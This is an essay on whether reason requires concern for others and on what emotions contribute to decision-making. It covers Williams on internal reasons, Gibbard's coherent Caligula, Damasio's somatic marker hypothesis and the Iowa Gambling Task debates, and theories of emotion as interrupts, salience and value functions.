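Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), thought it self-evident that one person's good matters no more than anyone else's from the point of view of the universe, and that a rational being ought to aim at the good in general. But he saw that an egoist could decline to adopt this point of view. If she claims that her happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, one can ask why it should count for more than other people's. If she claims only that she ought to pursue it, she has granted no premise from which to argue that she should also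 pursue theirs. Sidgwick never found a proof that benevolence is more rational than self-interest when the two conflict.

Peter Singer, in *The Expanding Circle* (1981), explains how people might come to take the impartial standpoint anyway. Members of a group have to justify their conduct to each other, and "it was good for me" will not satisfy the rest, so they have to find grounds that others could accept. Once they are used to doing this, they find it hard to explain why the same grounds should stop applying at the edge of the tribe or the nation. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator, because people who step onto it may go further than they meant to. This account of how concern for others could spread is plausible, but it applies only to people who want to justify themselves honestly. A tyrant who answers to nobody can refuse to reason this way, and he could also ignore the bargain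 among egoists from which David Gauthier hoped to derive moral rules.

### Williams on internal reasons

Bernard Williams thought any attempt to give people reasons regardless of what they care about would fail. In *Internal and external reasons*, he distinguishes two readings of the claim that someone has a reason to do something. On the internal reading, the claim is true only if doing it would serve one of their motives, while on the external reading it could be true even if they had no such motive.

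For Williams, a desire gives someone no reason to act if it depends on a false belief. Suppose a man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. Williams says he has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it. People can also have reasons they don't know about, and can discover new ones by deliberating. Their motives include loyalties, patterns of emotional reaction and long-term projects, as well as selfish desires.

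Williams counts imagination as part of deliberation. The daughter who is thinking of moving her father to the cheaper care home might picture him waking on his first night there in a room he doesn't recognise, and find that she no longer wants to move him. On Williams's view, she may have had a reason all along to leave him where he was. Williams thinks that when people tell someone she has a reason to do something, they are often guessing, optimistically, what she would care about if she thought harder.

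Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story, is a case where no such guess would be right. His family insist that he must join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but he hates everything about military life. If they say that he has a reason to enlist even though nothing he cares about could lead him to it, they mean an external reason. Williams argues that there are no such reasons:

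1. If something is a reason for Owen to enlist, it must be possible for him to enlist for that reason.
2. He will do so only if something motivates him, and so far nothing does.
3. He could acquire a motive by coming to believe that family honour is a reason to enlist. But a moving speech might bring that about, and the family need him to reach the belief by deliberating correctly.
4. To deliberate his way to a new motive, he must start from motives he already has.
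5. If his existing motives could lead him there, his reason was internal after all. If they could not, he has no rational route to it.

Williams concludes that external reason statements are false, incoherent or a misleading way of saying something else. Owen's family can still tell him that things would be better if he enlisted, and people can tell an egoist that he is cruel or inconsiderate. But Williams calls it "bluff" to accuse the egoist of being irrational when nothing he cares about supports the accusation.

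The argument depends mostly on the claim that deliberation has to start from existing motives, which a Kantian would deny. Kantians think that anyone who deliberates is already subject to certain requirements, just as anyone who forms beliefs is required not to contradict herself, whether or not she cares about consistency. Williams himself says that there are no fixed boundaries between rational thought and inspiration or conversion. He thinks this vagueness doesn't harm his view, but it makes it harder to be sure that rational thought could never lead to a wholly new concern.

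### What has coherent Caligula got wrong?

Allan Gibbard introduced an imaginary version of the Roman emperor Caligula that philosophers use to test how much the rationalist arguments can prove. This Caligula wants only to make other people suffer as much as possible. He has no false beliefs, his preferences are consistent, and he chooses the most effective means. His utility function would give everyone else's gains a negative weight and his own gains no weight.

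Sharon Street, who defends a Humean view, thinks that Caligula has no reason to stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* treats her view and Korsgaard's Kantian one as two varieties of a theory about the nature of practical reasons. Both are constructivists, and both think that what someone has reason to do depends on her own practical point of view. As Walden describes their disagreement, Korsgaard thinks that having such a point of view commits everyone to the categorical imperative, while Street thinks that it commits them to almost nothing. On Street's view, everything else depends on the attitudes a person happens to have.

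Caligula would be easier to criticise if he were at odds with himself. Street also discusses Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Richard Chappell's reply to her, describes one reading of the case, in which the man's preferences change at midnight. He schedules an agonising operation for Tuesday and bitterly regrets it when Tuesday comes. Street notes that his earlier and later selves would then effectively be at war. Caligula has no such conflict, because his aim is the same every day.

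A Kantian who relies on the formula of universal law must say that Caligula makes an exception for himself, because he couldn't carry out his plans if everyone else were as cruel as he is. But Caligula might be delighted to live in such a world, because it would contain far more suffering than he could cause alone, and he doesn't mind suffering himself. He would be like the founder of a famine charity who is glad to close it because everyone has enough to eat.

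Korsgaard must say that Caligula fails to value in his victims what he values in himself. Caligula can reply that he doesn't value his own humanity, and that he uses his ability to choose as he uses his legs, because he needs it to hurt people. So Korsgaard has to show that a person can't rely on this ability without valuing it for its own sake.

Nagel must say that Caligula fails to see that pain is bad whoever feels it. Nagel's argument for this starts from the reason each of us has to avoid our own pain, but Caligula takes painkillers only so that he can get back to work. He does think that other people's suffering is worth promoting. *Nagel's Internalism* explains that, for Nagel, a genuine value gives everyone a reason to promote it. If Caligula applied that principle to his own aim, he would conclude that everyone had a reason to spread suffering, which is horrible but consistent. Nagel's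 argument extends whatever values a person starts with to everyone, so it reaches the right answer only if those values are right.

Sidgwick and Singer have a similar problem. Caligula is already impartial between his victims, since he doesn't care whose suffering it is. They must say he has missed the truth that suffering is bad. That may well be true, and even obvious, but it isn't a claim about impartiality.

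None of these arguments shows that Caligula contradicts himself, but they work better against more ordinary people. A man who cheats others and is outraged when they cheat him thinks his interests give other people reasons, and he will struggle to explain why their interests give him none. Most real egoists are probably more like this man than like Caligula, and even the historical emperor presumably wanted safety and praise.

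A rationalist can also insist that Caligula is wrong even though nobody can prove it to him from premises he accepts. Someone who believed that the future would always be unlike the past could also have coherent beliefs, and we wouldn't conclude that he was right. On a substantive notion of rationality, Caligula fails to respond to a reason that exists. This position is respectable, but it gives up on deriving concern for others from reasoning as such. It also gives people who don't already agree little reason to change their minds. As Lillehammer remarks in *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons*, arguments from intuitions about particular cases fail to convince people who don't share those intuitions.

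### Would fully informed people come to agree?

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith tries to keep the link between reasons and desires without letting reasons vary from person to person. He holds that what a person has reason to do is what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational. Being fully rational involves having all the relevant true beliefs, no false ones, and desires that form a coherent and unified whole.

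For example, a woman might want to help her sister, an elderly neighbour and a colleague who has just lost his job. A general desire to help people in need would explain and unify these desires, as a scientific theory does with separate observations. Smith thinks she would be more rational if she acquired this general desire. He also thinks that if everyone improved their desires in this way, they would come to want the same things done in the same circumstances. Everyone would then have a reason to do what morality requires.

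Hills, in *Why Prefer a System of Desires*, objects that rational deliberation doesn't have to include making one's desires systematic. A person who wants to help her sister and her neighbour, and nobody else, may have unsystematic desires without having made any mistake. Even if rationality did require systematic desires, that would not clearly favour kindness. Caligula has only one desire, so his desires are already unified. Smith's view requires that he would give it up under full reflection, but coherence alone doesn't explain why he would. People have sometimes changed their minds and come to agree on moral questions, which gives some support to the hope that argument would lead to convergence, but those people shared a good deal to begin with.

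Richard Brandt expected less agreement. He called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", his term for repeated, vivid exposure to all the relevant information. A man who is terrified of dogs because one bit him when he was four might lose the fear after thinking carefully about how harmless most dogs are. If so, the fear counts as irrational on Brandt's account.

Brandt thought that benevolence would pass this test. According to Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, he argued that children respond to other people's feelings in their second year, supposedly too early to have learned to do so, and that something which appears so early is hard to extinguish. In a fully rational person, benevolence would reach further than usual, covering future generations as much as the present one. Piper calls the claim about infants controversial. She also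 points out that, even if it is true, benevolence is at best like the desire for food, rational only for people who have it and would still have it after the therapy.

On Brandt's theory, information can preserve or extend a concern that someone already has, but it can't be relied on to create one. Some cruel people might lose their cruelty in cognitive psychotherapy, perhaps because it rests on contempt for a group they know little about, but Gibbard's Caligula would keep his because he already has all the facts.

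### Concern without feeling

If reason does require concern for others, as rationalists claim, a perfectly rational adviser would have to count the father's fear as a reason against moving him, whether or not the daughter mentioned it. Leaving it out would be the same general kind of mistake as getting the fees wrong. But none of these arguments requires the adviser to feel anything. Nagel's altruist acts because another person's interest is a reason to act, and Kant thought that someone with no sympathy could still help people out of duty.

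The adviser would need cognitive empathy, because he can't give proper weight to a fear he hasn't noticed, but he would not need to share the fear. Piper makes a related point against Brandt, who infers a desire for other people's happiness from empathic and sympathetic feelings. She says there is no necessary connection between the feelings and the desire.

If a rationalist argument succeeds, a perfectly rational agent could not be indifferent to other people, but it might still lack affective empathy. A rationalist could still recommend feeling to human beings if they reason badly without it, but whether they do depends on how human minds work, which an analysis of reason cannot settle.

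## How people decide after brain injury dulls their emotions

Some people lose much of their emotional response through brain injury but keep their intelligence, memory and language. They are probably the closest real examples of people who can reason well and feel little. The best-known argument about them comes from the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who wrote in *Descartes' Error* (1994) that they make bad decisions because they feel too little, and that losing emotion has therefore made them less rational.

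### Elliot

Damasio called one of his patients Elliot. Psychiatric Times' *Antonio Damasio’s Descartes’ Error*, a book review, describes him as an intelligent and successful professional in his thirties who lost parts of both frontal lobes to a meningioma, a tumour of the membranes around the brain. The tumour was benign but the size of a small orange, according to Time's *Glimpses of the Mind*. After surgeons removed it, scans showed damage to the front of both frontal lobes, mostly on the right. Damasio's theory concerns one part of this area, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), which lies low in the middle of the frontal lobes.

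After the operation, Elliot scored well above normal on an IQ test and still had a wry sense of humour. But he had trouble keeping appointments and making decisions, and he lost much of his savings on bad investments. He was refused disability benefits because he was physically healthy and his mind seemed intact, so he went to Damasio hoping for proof that something was wrong with him. Time reports that he did not seem bothered by the harm he was doing to himself.

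Damasio's group at the University of Iowa also published test results for a patient they called E.V.R., whom many researchers take to be the same man. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994), in *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex*, report that E.V.R. got perfect scores on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people have to work out an unstated rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. He was also good at making rough estimates, judging how recently or how often he had seen something, and holding information in mind. His solutions to social problems and ethical dilemmas described to him were comparable to those of healthy people. Yet in his own life he often made decisions against his best interests and did not learn from his mistakes.

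On these tests, E.V.R. looks a lot like the unmoved adviser. If a stranger had asked him about a risky business proposal, he could probably have listed her options and their possible consequences, but he chose badly when the decision was his own.

The case suggests that knowing what a sensible person would do is not enough to make someone do it. But it can't show that a lack of emotion was the cause, because a large tumour and an operation can damage several abilities. Accounts also differ on whether the man was impulsive after his surgery. Psychiatric Times, which calls him Elliot, says he was, while Bechara and colleagues, who call him E.V.R., write that he was not.

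### The somatic marker hypothesis

Damasio's explanation is called the somatic marker hypothesis, "somatic" meaning bodily. Suppose a woman once lent money to a charming acquaintance and never got it back. Years later, another charming acquaintance asks her for a loan. According to the hypothesis:

1. When the first loan went bad, she had an unpleasant bodily reaction.
2. Her brain learned to connect that reaction with outcomes of this kind. The vmPFC is essential for making the connection.
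3. When she imagines lending money again, some of the reaction comes back. Her stomach may tighten, or her brain may represent the bodily change without her body actually changing.
4. The reaction marks the loan as a bad option, so she may reject it before she has finished working out the odds.

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, quote Damasio's description of a negative somatic marker as an "alarm bell" and a positive one as a "beacon of incentive". People may not notice these signals. The signals don't replace reasoning, since a person can still think carefully about whatever options remain. A marker works rather like a value function in machine learning, which is a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation.

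A person without markers could still list her options and predict their results, but no option would feel better or worse than another. She might take a very long time to decide, or choose whatever attracted her at that moment. This would explain why E.V.R. made bad choices despite knowing so much.

### Four decks of cards

When Damasio proposed the idea, no laboratory test could reproduce his patients' failures. Bechara and colleagues designed a card game, now known as the Iowa Gambling Task, to do this. The player borrows $2,000 in play money and has to make as much profit as possible by turning over cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card pays something, but some also carry a penalty. The player does not know the payoffs in advance, or that the game will end after 100 cards.

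| Deck | Pay per card | Penalties in the first ten cards | Result after ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | $250 loss |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | $250 loss |
| C | $50 | Five, totalling $250 | $250 gain |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | $250 gain |

On average, each card from decks A and B loses $25, and each card from decks C and D gains $25. But the bad decks look good at first. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* lists deck B's only penalty on the ninth card. A player who takes eight cards from deck B is $800 ahead, twice what she would have made from deck D, but the ninth card leaves her $350 behind.

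Bechara and colleagues gave the game to 44 healthy people, to E.V.R. and six other patients with vmPFC damage, and to nine patients with damage elsewhere in the brain. The healthy players tried all the decks, took quite a few cards from A and B, and gradually moved to C and D. The nine patients with other injuries did about as well. E.V.R. and the six others with vmPFC damage also tried all the decks but kept going back to A and B, taking more cards from them than from the good decks. E.V.R. did no better when he played again a month later, the day after that, and six months after that, whereas healthy players improved with practice.

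The researchers concluded that the patients were insensitive to the future and guided by immediate prospects. To check whether the patients were instead too fond of rewards or indifferent to punishment, they reversed the game so that the punishments came early and the rewards later. In then-unpublished results, the early punishments influenced the patients more than the later rewards did, which fits neither alternative.

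In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), the Iowa group reported a version of the experiment that also measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly and which psychologists use as a sign of emotional arousal. The researchers stopped the game after 20 cards, and then after every ten, to ask the players what they knew and how they felt about the game. Healthy players' skin conductance began to rise just before they drew from a risky deck. According to the researchers, this happened before the players knew that the deck was risky, and the players also began to make good choices before they knew which strategy was best. They usually had a hunch by about the 50th card and a clear understanding by about the 80th.

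The vmPFC patients showed a skin response after they won or lost, but they never developed one before a risky draw. Several eventually worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing from them. The researchers concluded that unconscious signals guide people before conscious knowledge does, and that without these signals, knowledge may not be enough.

### How much do the players know?

The psychologists Tiago Maia and James McClelland doubted that the healthy players had been choosing well without knowing why. The Iowa researchers had asked only broad questions, such as "Tell me all you know about what is going on in this game". People answering such questions often leave things out, especially things they aren't sure about.

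Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, had 40 students play the game. Twenty of them answered the original questions, and their results matched those of the 1997 study. The other twenty had to rate each deck, estimate its average result, and say which one they would choose if they had to stay with it for the rest of the game. They also estimated how much each deck paid, how often it carried a penalty, and how big the penalties were. Maia and McClelland used these last three answers to calculate what each player should expect from a card:

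expected result = usual pay − (chance of a penalty × average penalty)

For deck A, a player with accurate estimates would calculate 100 − (0.5 × 250), an average loss of $25 per card. Maia and McClelland classified decks as good or bad based on the cards each player had already seen, because someone who has drawn only the first eight cards from deck B has good reason to like it.

Nearly all the players who chose well could say which decks were better, and most gave figures that supported their choice. Players reported the best strategy more reliably than they followed it. Maia and McClelland (2005) later added that by the 50th card, at least 80 per cent of the players knew that the $50 decks were the good ones. They noted that the 1997 study's evidence that people chose well before they had even a hunch was not statistically significant.

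This removes most of the reason to think that bodily signals guide players before they know anything useful, though Maia and McClelland accept that it doesn't rule out such signals. In their 2005 reply, Bechara and colleagues say the hypothesis is about whether an emotional signal is present, regardless of whether the person is also conscious of the facts. They say the new results support them, since the students often knew the best strategy but didn't follow it. Maia and McClelland offer a simpler explanation, that a sensible player who is still unsure about the decks will sometimes try the others to learn more.

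The reply is a fair defence of the hypothesis, but it makes the game weaker evidence for it. If players already know that deck B is dangerous, their sweating may result from that knowledge and have no effect on their choices. Sweating may not even indicate that a deck is bad. Maia and McClelland describe an experiment by Tomb and colleagues in which the good decks had the most variable payoffs. Players sweated more before drawing from those decks, and chose them anyway. The Iowa group answered that the sweating in that experiment might have reflected a positive marker. But if the same response can mark a deck as good or bad, the brain needs some other signal to tell which.

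The patients who knew which decks were bad and still chose them are stronger evidence for Damasio's side. Maia and McClelland tested no patients, so their experiment can't explain this behavior, but they suggest that the injury might have broken the connection between knowledge and action somewhere, without involving bodily signals.

### Changing the order of the cards

In *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage* (2005), the neuroscientists Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested a different explanation of the patients' choices. As they describe it, the game requires players to overcome an initial attraction to the high-paying decks. Perhaps the patients could tell good decks from bad ones but found it hard to abandon a deck that had started well.

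Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards within each deck so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start, but kept the rest of the game the same. Maia and McClelland report that patients with vmPFC damage then did about as well as healthy players overall. This is hard to explain if the patients had no markers to warn them, because the bad decks still lost money and should still have been hard for them to avoid.

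Reversal learning is the ability to change one's response when rewards and penalties swap places. In an earlier experiment, Fellows and Farah found that patients with vmPFC damage learned a simple task normally but did badly once the rewarded response changed. In a similar 1994 study by Rolls and colleagues, patients saw one of two patterns on a screen and won points by touching one pattern but not the other. When the researchers switched which pattern to touch, patients with damage low in the frontal lobes could say that the rule had changed but kept responding as before, much as someone might know that deck B is bad and choose it again. In both studies, patients who had more difficulty with reversal learning also tended to have more difficulty in daily life.

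Bechara and colleagues reply that a person needs a signal to stop a response that used to be rewarded, and that this signal is a somatic marker. They add that the patients leave a bad deck after a big loss, as healthy players do, but return to it sooner and more often. Maia and McClelland answer that the vmPFC has direct connections to the striatum, a deeper brain region involved in choosing actions. The signal to stop could therefore travel within the brain, without passing through the body or the brain's representation of the body.

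The experiment with reordered decks is probably the most damaging criticism of the original interpretation of the game. It also undermines the claim that the patients ignore the future. In this game, a card's penalty arrives as soon as the player turns the card over, so even someone who cared only about the next card would do better with decks C and D. But while difficulty with reversals might explain why Elliot kept making bad investments, it less easily explains why he had trouble making decisions in the first place.

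Both sides accept that damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region higher up and further to the side that is important for working memory, can also impair play. Some patients in the 1994 study's brain-damaged comparison group had injuries there, though that group did well. A low score therefore doesn't show that someone lacks emotional signals, since she may have lost track of the cards.

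### Later evidence on bodily signals

In their 2006 review, *The somatic marker hypothesis*, Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence noted that the evidence came largely from this one game and concluded that the hypothesis needed more empirical support.

Some modest support has come since then. In *Sweating the small stuff*, Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019) combined the results of 15 studies and found that players whose skin conductance rose more before a draw tended to do better. The correlation was 0.22, so differences in this response accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in performance. Few of the studies reported following standard procedures for the game or the measurements. The correlation also can't show whether the sweating helped people choose or people sweated because they had understood the game.

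Newer experiments have not settled whether the somatic marker hypothesis is correct. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* (2023) describes two studies that measured skin conductance after wins and losses. In the first, conductance rose more after losses, as the hypothesis predicts, but the effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for how far the player had progressed in the game. In the second, it rose after gains. A 2025 review, *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, still discusses the somatic marker account alongside more purely cognitive explanations of how people learn the game.

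### When dulled emotion pays

Damasio described a case in which feeling less was an advantage. One of his patients with vmPFC damage was driving on an icy road. Other drivers hit the ice, braked in panic and skidded. The patient remembered not to brake, steered gently and drove on.

In *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion* (2005), Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues tested whether such patients might also do better with money. Each player started with $20 and played 20 rounds. In each round, players could keep a dollar or bet it on a coin toss. They lost the dollar if they lost the toss and received $2.50 if they won, so a $1 bet returned $1.25 on average. Someone who bet every time had only about a 13 per cent chance of finishing with less than $20.

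The researchers compared 15 patients with damage to brain areas involved in emotion, seven patients with damage elsewhere, and 19 healthy people.

| Group | Rounds in which they bet | Bets after a loss | Bets after a win | Average final amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to emotion areas | 83.7% | 85.2% | 84.0% | $25.70 |
| Damage elsewhere | 60.7% | 37.1% | 75.0% | $20.07 |
| Healthy | 57.6% | 40.5% | 61.7% | $22.80 |

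All three groups bet often at first, but the healthy players and the patients with damage elsewhere became more cautious as the game went on, especially after a loss. This was a mistake, because losing one toss of a fair coin doesn't change the odds of the next, and each round a player sat out cost her 25 cents on average. Shiv and colleagues explain the caution as myopic loss aversion, the tendency to judge gambles one at a time and be put off by the possible loss in each. For example, most people will refuse a single even chance of winning $200 or losing $150, although it is worth $25 on average.

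Turning down a favourable bet can be rational, since expected utility theory allows people to dislike risk. But a steady dislike of risk would not explain why the healthy players were happy to bet until they lost a dollar and then became reluctant. Fear is a more natural explanation, though the researchers inferred it from the choices and the sites of the injuries and did not measure it during the game.

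How often people bet is better evidence than how much money they made. The patients with damage to emotion areas finished $2.90 ahead of the healthy players, but on these odds their extra bets should have earned them only about $1.30, so the rest was presumably luck. The patients with damage elsewhere must have been unlucky, since they bet slightly more often than the healthy players but ended up with less.

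It isn't clear that the winning patients judged the bet well, either. All 15 had done badly on the Iowa Gambling Task, and they may have been willing to take risks in both games, though only the coin toss rewarded it. The experiment never offered them a coin toss that was a bad bet, so we don't know whether they would have turned one down. Shiv and colleagues also note that players know the odds of the coin toss from the start but have to learn the odds in the Iowa task. Emotion might help with one kind of decision and hinder the other, but the researchers say they don't know whether this explains the results.

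Bechara has speculated that successful investors might be "functional psychopaths" who control their emotions unusually well or feel them less intensely (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2005), but the coin-toss experiment included no professional investors. In the same article, Shiv stressed that people with this sort of brain damage typically lose their jobs and friends.

### Is it emotion or one part of the brain?

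Elliot's case does not establish that people need emotion to decide well, because the vmPFC has several functions and an injury can disrupt more than one of them. Maia and McClelland explain that damage to the human vmPFC typically affects several of nearly a dozen smaller areas. Some of these areas may help produce bodily reactions, while others may help change a habit that no longer brings rewards. The patients' missing skin responses and bad choices could then be separate effects of one injury, just as a stroke can weaken someone's arm and slur her speech without either problem causing the other. Researchers have already found that separate parts of the amygdala, another region involved in emotion, control bodily reactions and learned actions.

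The coin-toss study is better evidence about emotion in general, because the patients had injuries in different parts of the brain. Eight of the 15 had damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, which overlaps with the vmPFC, three to the amygdala, and four to regions on the right side of the brain that register the state of the body. These groups bet in 79, 85 and 91 per cent of rounds respectively, all far more often than the healthy players. The groups are very small, but the injured regions all have a role in emotion. The clearest evidence about emotion, rather than about one part of the brain, therefore comes from a game in which emotion made people choose worse.

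Volz and Hertwig (2016) argue that an emotion's influence is reasonable to the extent that the emotion fits the environment, and that no emotion is rational or irrational in itself. This seems right for both games. A bad feeling about deck B is useful because the deck will keep losing money, but the same feeling about a coin that has just come up heads is useless.

Elliot and the patients like him still had emotions. The vmPFC patients in the card game reacted to wins and losses, and they moved away from a deck that had just cost them a lot. They lacked a response before a risky choice, so their behaviour can't show how someone with no feelings would decide. The card game and the coin toss also tested only how well people looked after their own money, which they could do without caring about anyone else. Researchers have also given moral dilemmas to patients with vmPFC damage.

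## What emotions do for an agent with limited time and knowledge

People with dulled emotions may decide badly partly because nobody has time to think everything through. Suppose someone playing a game on her own has ten possible moves at every turn and wants to plan six turns ahead. She has a million sequences to compare. At one second each, this would take more than eleven days without sleep, and planning seven turns ahead would take almost four months.

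If she has learned roughly how promising each position is, she can compare the ten positions she could reach next, choose the best, and do the same on each later turn. This takes ten comparisons per turn, or sixty over the six turns, so she can choose a move in the time she has. Her estimates may be wrong, and she may miss a brilliant sequence that begins with an unpromising move.

Most decisions are harder than this because nobody provides a list of moves. The daughter who is thinking of moving her father has to come up with options, remember the facts that matter, and notice if something more urgent happens. Several theorists think emotions help with these tasks.

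### Emotions as interruptions

Herbert Simon's *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967) answers the psychologist Ulric Neisser's criticism of computer models of thought. Neisser had pointed out that human thinking is closely linked to emotion and serves many motives at once, while the programs of the time had almost no emotion and usually a single goal.

Simon assumed that a mind can do only a few things at a time, but argued that it could still serve many goals without emotion by putting them in a queue and dealing with one at a time. It could also stop working on a goal once the result was good enough, which he called "satisficing". But a queue fails when something can't wait, such as a fire that starts while a cook is chopping onions.

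Simon therefore added an interrupt system, a part of the mind that checks almost continuously for urgent needs and can set aside whatever the person is doing. The trigger might be a loud noise, a bodily need such as hunger, or a memory that makes her anxious. A new goal then replaces the old one, which she may resume later or abandon. Simon identified emotion with this mechanism. In the cook's case, fear replaces the goal of making dinner with the goal of putting out the fire.

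On this account, emotion usually helps, but it becomes disruptive if an intense stimulus keeps interrupting the response to it. The cook might start towards the tap, look back at the flames, start towards the door, and reach neither.

The theory also explains why emotion often fades with practice. A beginner on a bicycle keeps interrupting her conversation to watch the road, while a skilled cyclist can ride and talk at once. Simon thought other people provoke so much emotion because they are the most active and unpredictable part of our surroundings and matter most to us. An experienced salesman finds customers less stressful because he can predict them better.

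Simon's theory explains fear better than it explains some other emotions. He admitted that it probably doesn't explain the intense emotion people can feel when listening to music, and a widow's grief a year after the funeral doesn't seem to direct her to any urgent task. Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) place Simon in a tradition that traces emotions to interruptions and conflicts among a person's goals. But even an agent with one final goal would need interrupts, since a paperclip maximiser, for example, would have to stop ordering wire if its factory caught fire.

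### Emotions and what comes to mind

An agent also has to work out which facts matter. In a 1987 book, the philosopher Ronald de Sousa called this "the philosophers' frame problem", after a related problem in artificial intelligence. People know a vast number of things and need only a few at any moment. But if they had to check each fact for relevance, they would never finish. In *What Can Information Encapsulation Tell Us About Emotional Rationality?*, Raamy Majeed recalls Daniel Dennett's story of a robot that wastes time considering everything it knows while a bomb ticks.

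The same problem arises with inferences. A woman who hears footsteps behind her at night could infer that the person has feet, that the pavement is solid, and so on without end. These inferences are all valid, but she can't use logic to decide which are worth drawing. De Sousa answers that emotions control what is salient, meaning what stands out and gets attention. Her fear makes her wonder whether the footsteps are getting closer and where the nearest open shop is.

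This may be the best reason to want some feeling in the unmoved adviser. He could reason perfectly from every fact he considers and still never consider the father's fear, because the daughter didn't mention it and he had many other things to check. A kinder adviser might think of it immediately. A checklist that included the question "Who else will this affect?" could make the unmoved adviser think of it too, at least in cases its author foresaw.

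De Sousa suggested that emotions narrow our thinking by temporarily imitating a feature of perception called information encapsulation. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of the same length look unequal even after you measure them, because knowing their lengths doesn't change how you see them. Fear can work the same way, as when someone who knows that flying is safe is terrified throughout the flight.

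Majeed argues that emotions can direct attention without ignoring what we know. They feel good or bad, and so present their objects as good or bad, which draws us to some information and away from other information. This can happen while we use background knowledge. Dennett's robot, for example, would probably need to remember where the exits were. Majeed thinks that being cut off from background knowledge (encapsulation) does save time and effort, which helps if there is a snake on the path, and that it stops knowledge from overriding the emotion. This is harmful when the knowledge is right, as it is for the frightened passenger.

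Juliette Vazard challenges the idea that emotions are faulty when they miss the most important features of a situation, because she doesn't think tracking those features is their function. De Sousa could accept this and still say that emotions control attention. But rolling dice would also narrow the options and end the paralysis. To improve judgement, emotions must pick out the right things reasonably often, and the frame problem doesn't guarantee that they do.

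### Making the best use of a limited mind

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, offer a way to judge whether a mental shortcut is worth having. A mind is resource-rational if it makes the best use of its limited time and computing power. To assess a method of deciding, one subtracts the cost of using it from the value of the decisions it produces:

value of a method = expected utility of the result − expected cost of the thinking

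Suppose a diner could study the whole menu and get a meal worth 10 to her, using time and effort worth 4. Or she could order the first dish she likes, which would be worth 8 and take time and effort worth 1. Studying the menu has a net value of 6 and the quick method has a net value of 7, so she should order quickly. If she were choosing a surgeon, and the results mattered ten times as much but the time and effort stayed the same, the careful method would have a net value of 96 and the quick one 79. Quick decisions therefore aren't always resource-rational.

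The diner can't be expected to do this calculation before every meal, since it would take more effort than it saved. Lieder and Griffiths think evolution and learning have already found good methods for most of our decisions. Their definition doesn't mention emotion, but an emotional reaction could be one of these methods. Fear of a growling animal takes almost no thought, and it can protect a child who has never been bitten, making up for her lack of knowledge as well as her lack of time.

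An emotion can also be a good method overall and fail on a particular occasion. Braking when frightened is usually sensible, even though it made drivers skid on Damasio's icy road. But an emotion isn't necessarily worth having just because people have it. Lieder and Griffiths say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are, and present the idea mainly as a tool for building models of the mind. They also cite research in which people making simple visual judgements gathered more information than was worth their time.

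### Are emotions a value function?

The player who judged positions by how promising they looked was using a value function, a learned estimate of future reward. The concept of a value function comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. A somatic marker provides roughly the same kind of estimate.

One common way to learn these estimates uses the temporal-difference error, which compares what the system expected with what it has just found out:

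error = reward + γ × value of the next situation − value of the current situation

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the player thinks her position is worth 6 points. She makes a move, scores nothing, and reaches a position she thinks is worth only 2. If γ is 0.9, the error in her first estimate is 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 6 = −4.2. She then adjusts that estimate by part of the error. If she uses half, her new estimate is 6 − 2.1 = 3.9 points. She has learned before the game ends that the first position was worse than she thought.

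In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 podcast, the former OpenAI researcher told Dwarkesh Patel about a man who stopped feeling emotion after brain damage and took hours to choose his socks. Patel asked what in machine learning corresponds to emotion, and suggested that the man had lost something like a value function. Sutskever agreed that emotion "should be some kind of a value function thing", but he didn't think there was a great analogy, because value functions weren't prominent in AI work at the time.

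The comparison works well in one respect, because emotions also give early warnings. A chess player who loses a piece knows long before the game ends that she has blundered, and someone who is uneasy about lending money gets a similar warning before she has lost any. Sutskever also suggested that emotions are useful in so many situations because they are simple, even though our world is very different from the one in which they evolved.

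But an emotion does more than rate a situation, which is all a value function does. A frightened person and an angry one might rate a situation as equally bad, yet fear makes a person want to run away and anger makes her want to fight. *A generic self-learning emotional framework for machines* proposes that emotions correspond to patterns over time in things like recent and expected rewards. Disappointment, for example, seems closer to the prediction error than to the value, since a player whose prospects have just fallen from 6 to 2 is likely to be disappointed, while one whose prospects have been 2 all afternoon may just be bored.

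Emotions can also change people's goals and the options they consider. Schreiber and Hallquist (2026), in *Neural Bases of Affect-Based Impulsivity*, describe an imaginary woman called Ada who is trying to fix her television when she and her boyfriend begin to argue. She feels ashamed, and her goal changes from watching her programme to getting rid of the shame. She now considers drinking, calming herself in some other way, or going home to talk. When she imagines talking, she pictures them shouting and storming off to separate rooms, and she may not go on to imagine them making up. She gets drunk, which leads to another argument.

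Ada has saved herself some thinking by dropping a line of thought as soon as it became painful. The game player has to drop lines of thought too, but the one Ada dropped might have ended well. Schreiber and Hallquist offer this explanation as part of a theory of impulsive behaviour that still needs testing. If the theory is even roughly right, emotions affect how people search through their options as well as how they value what they find.

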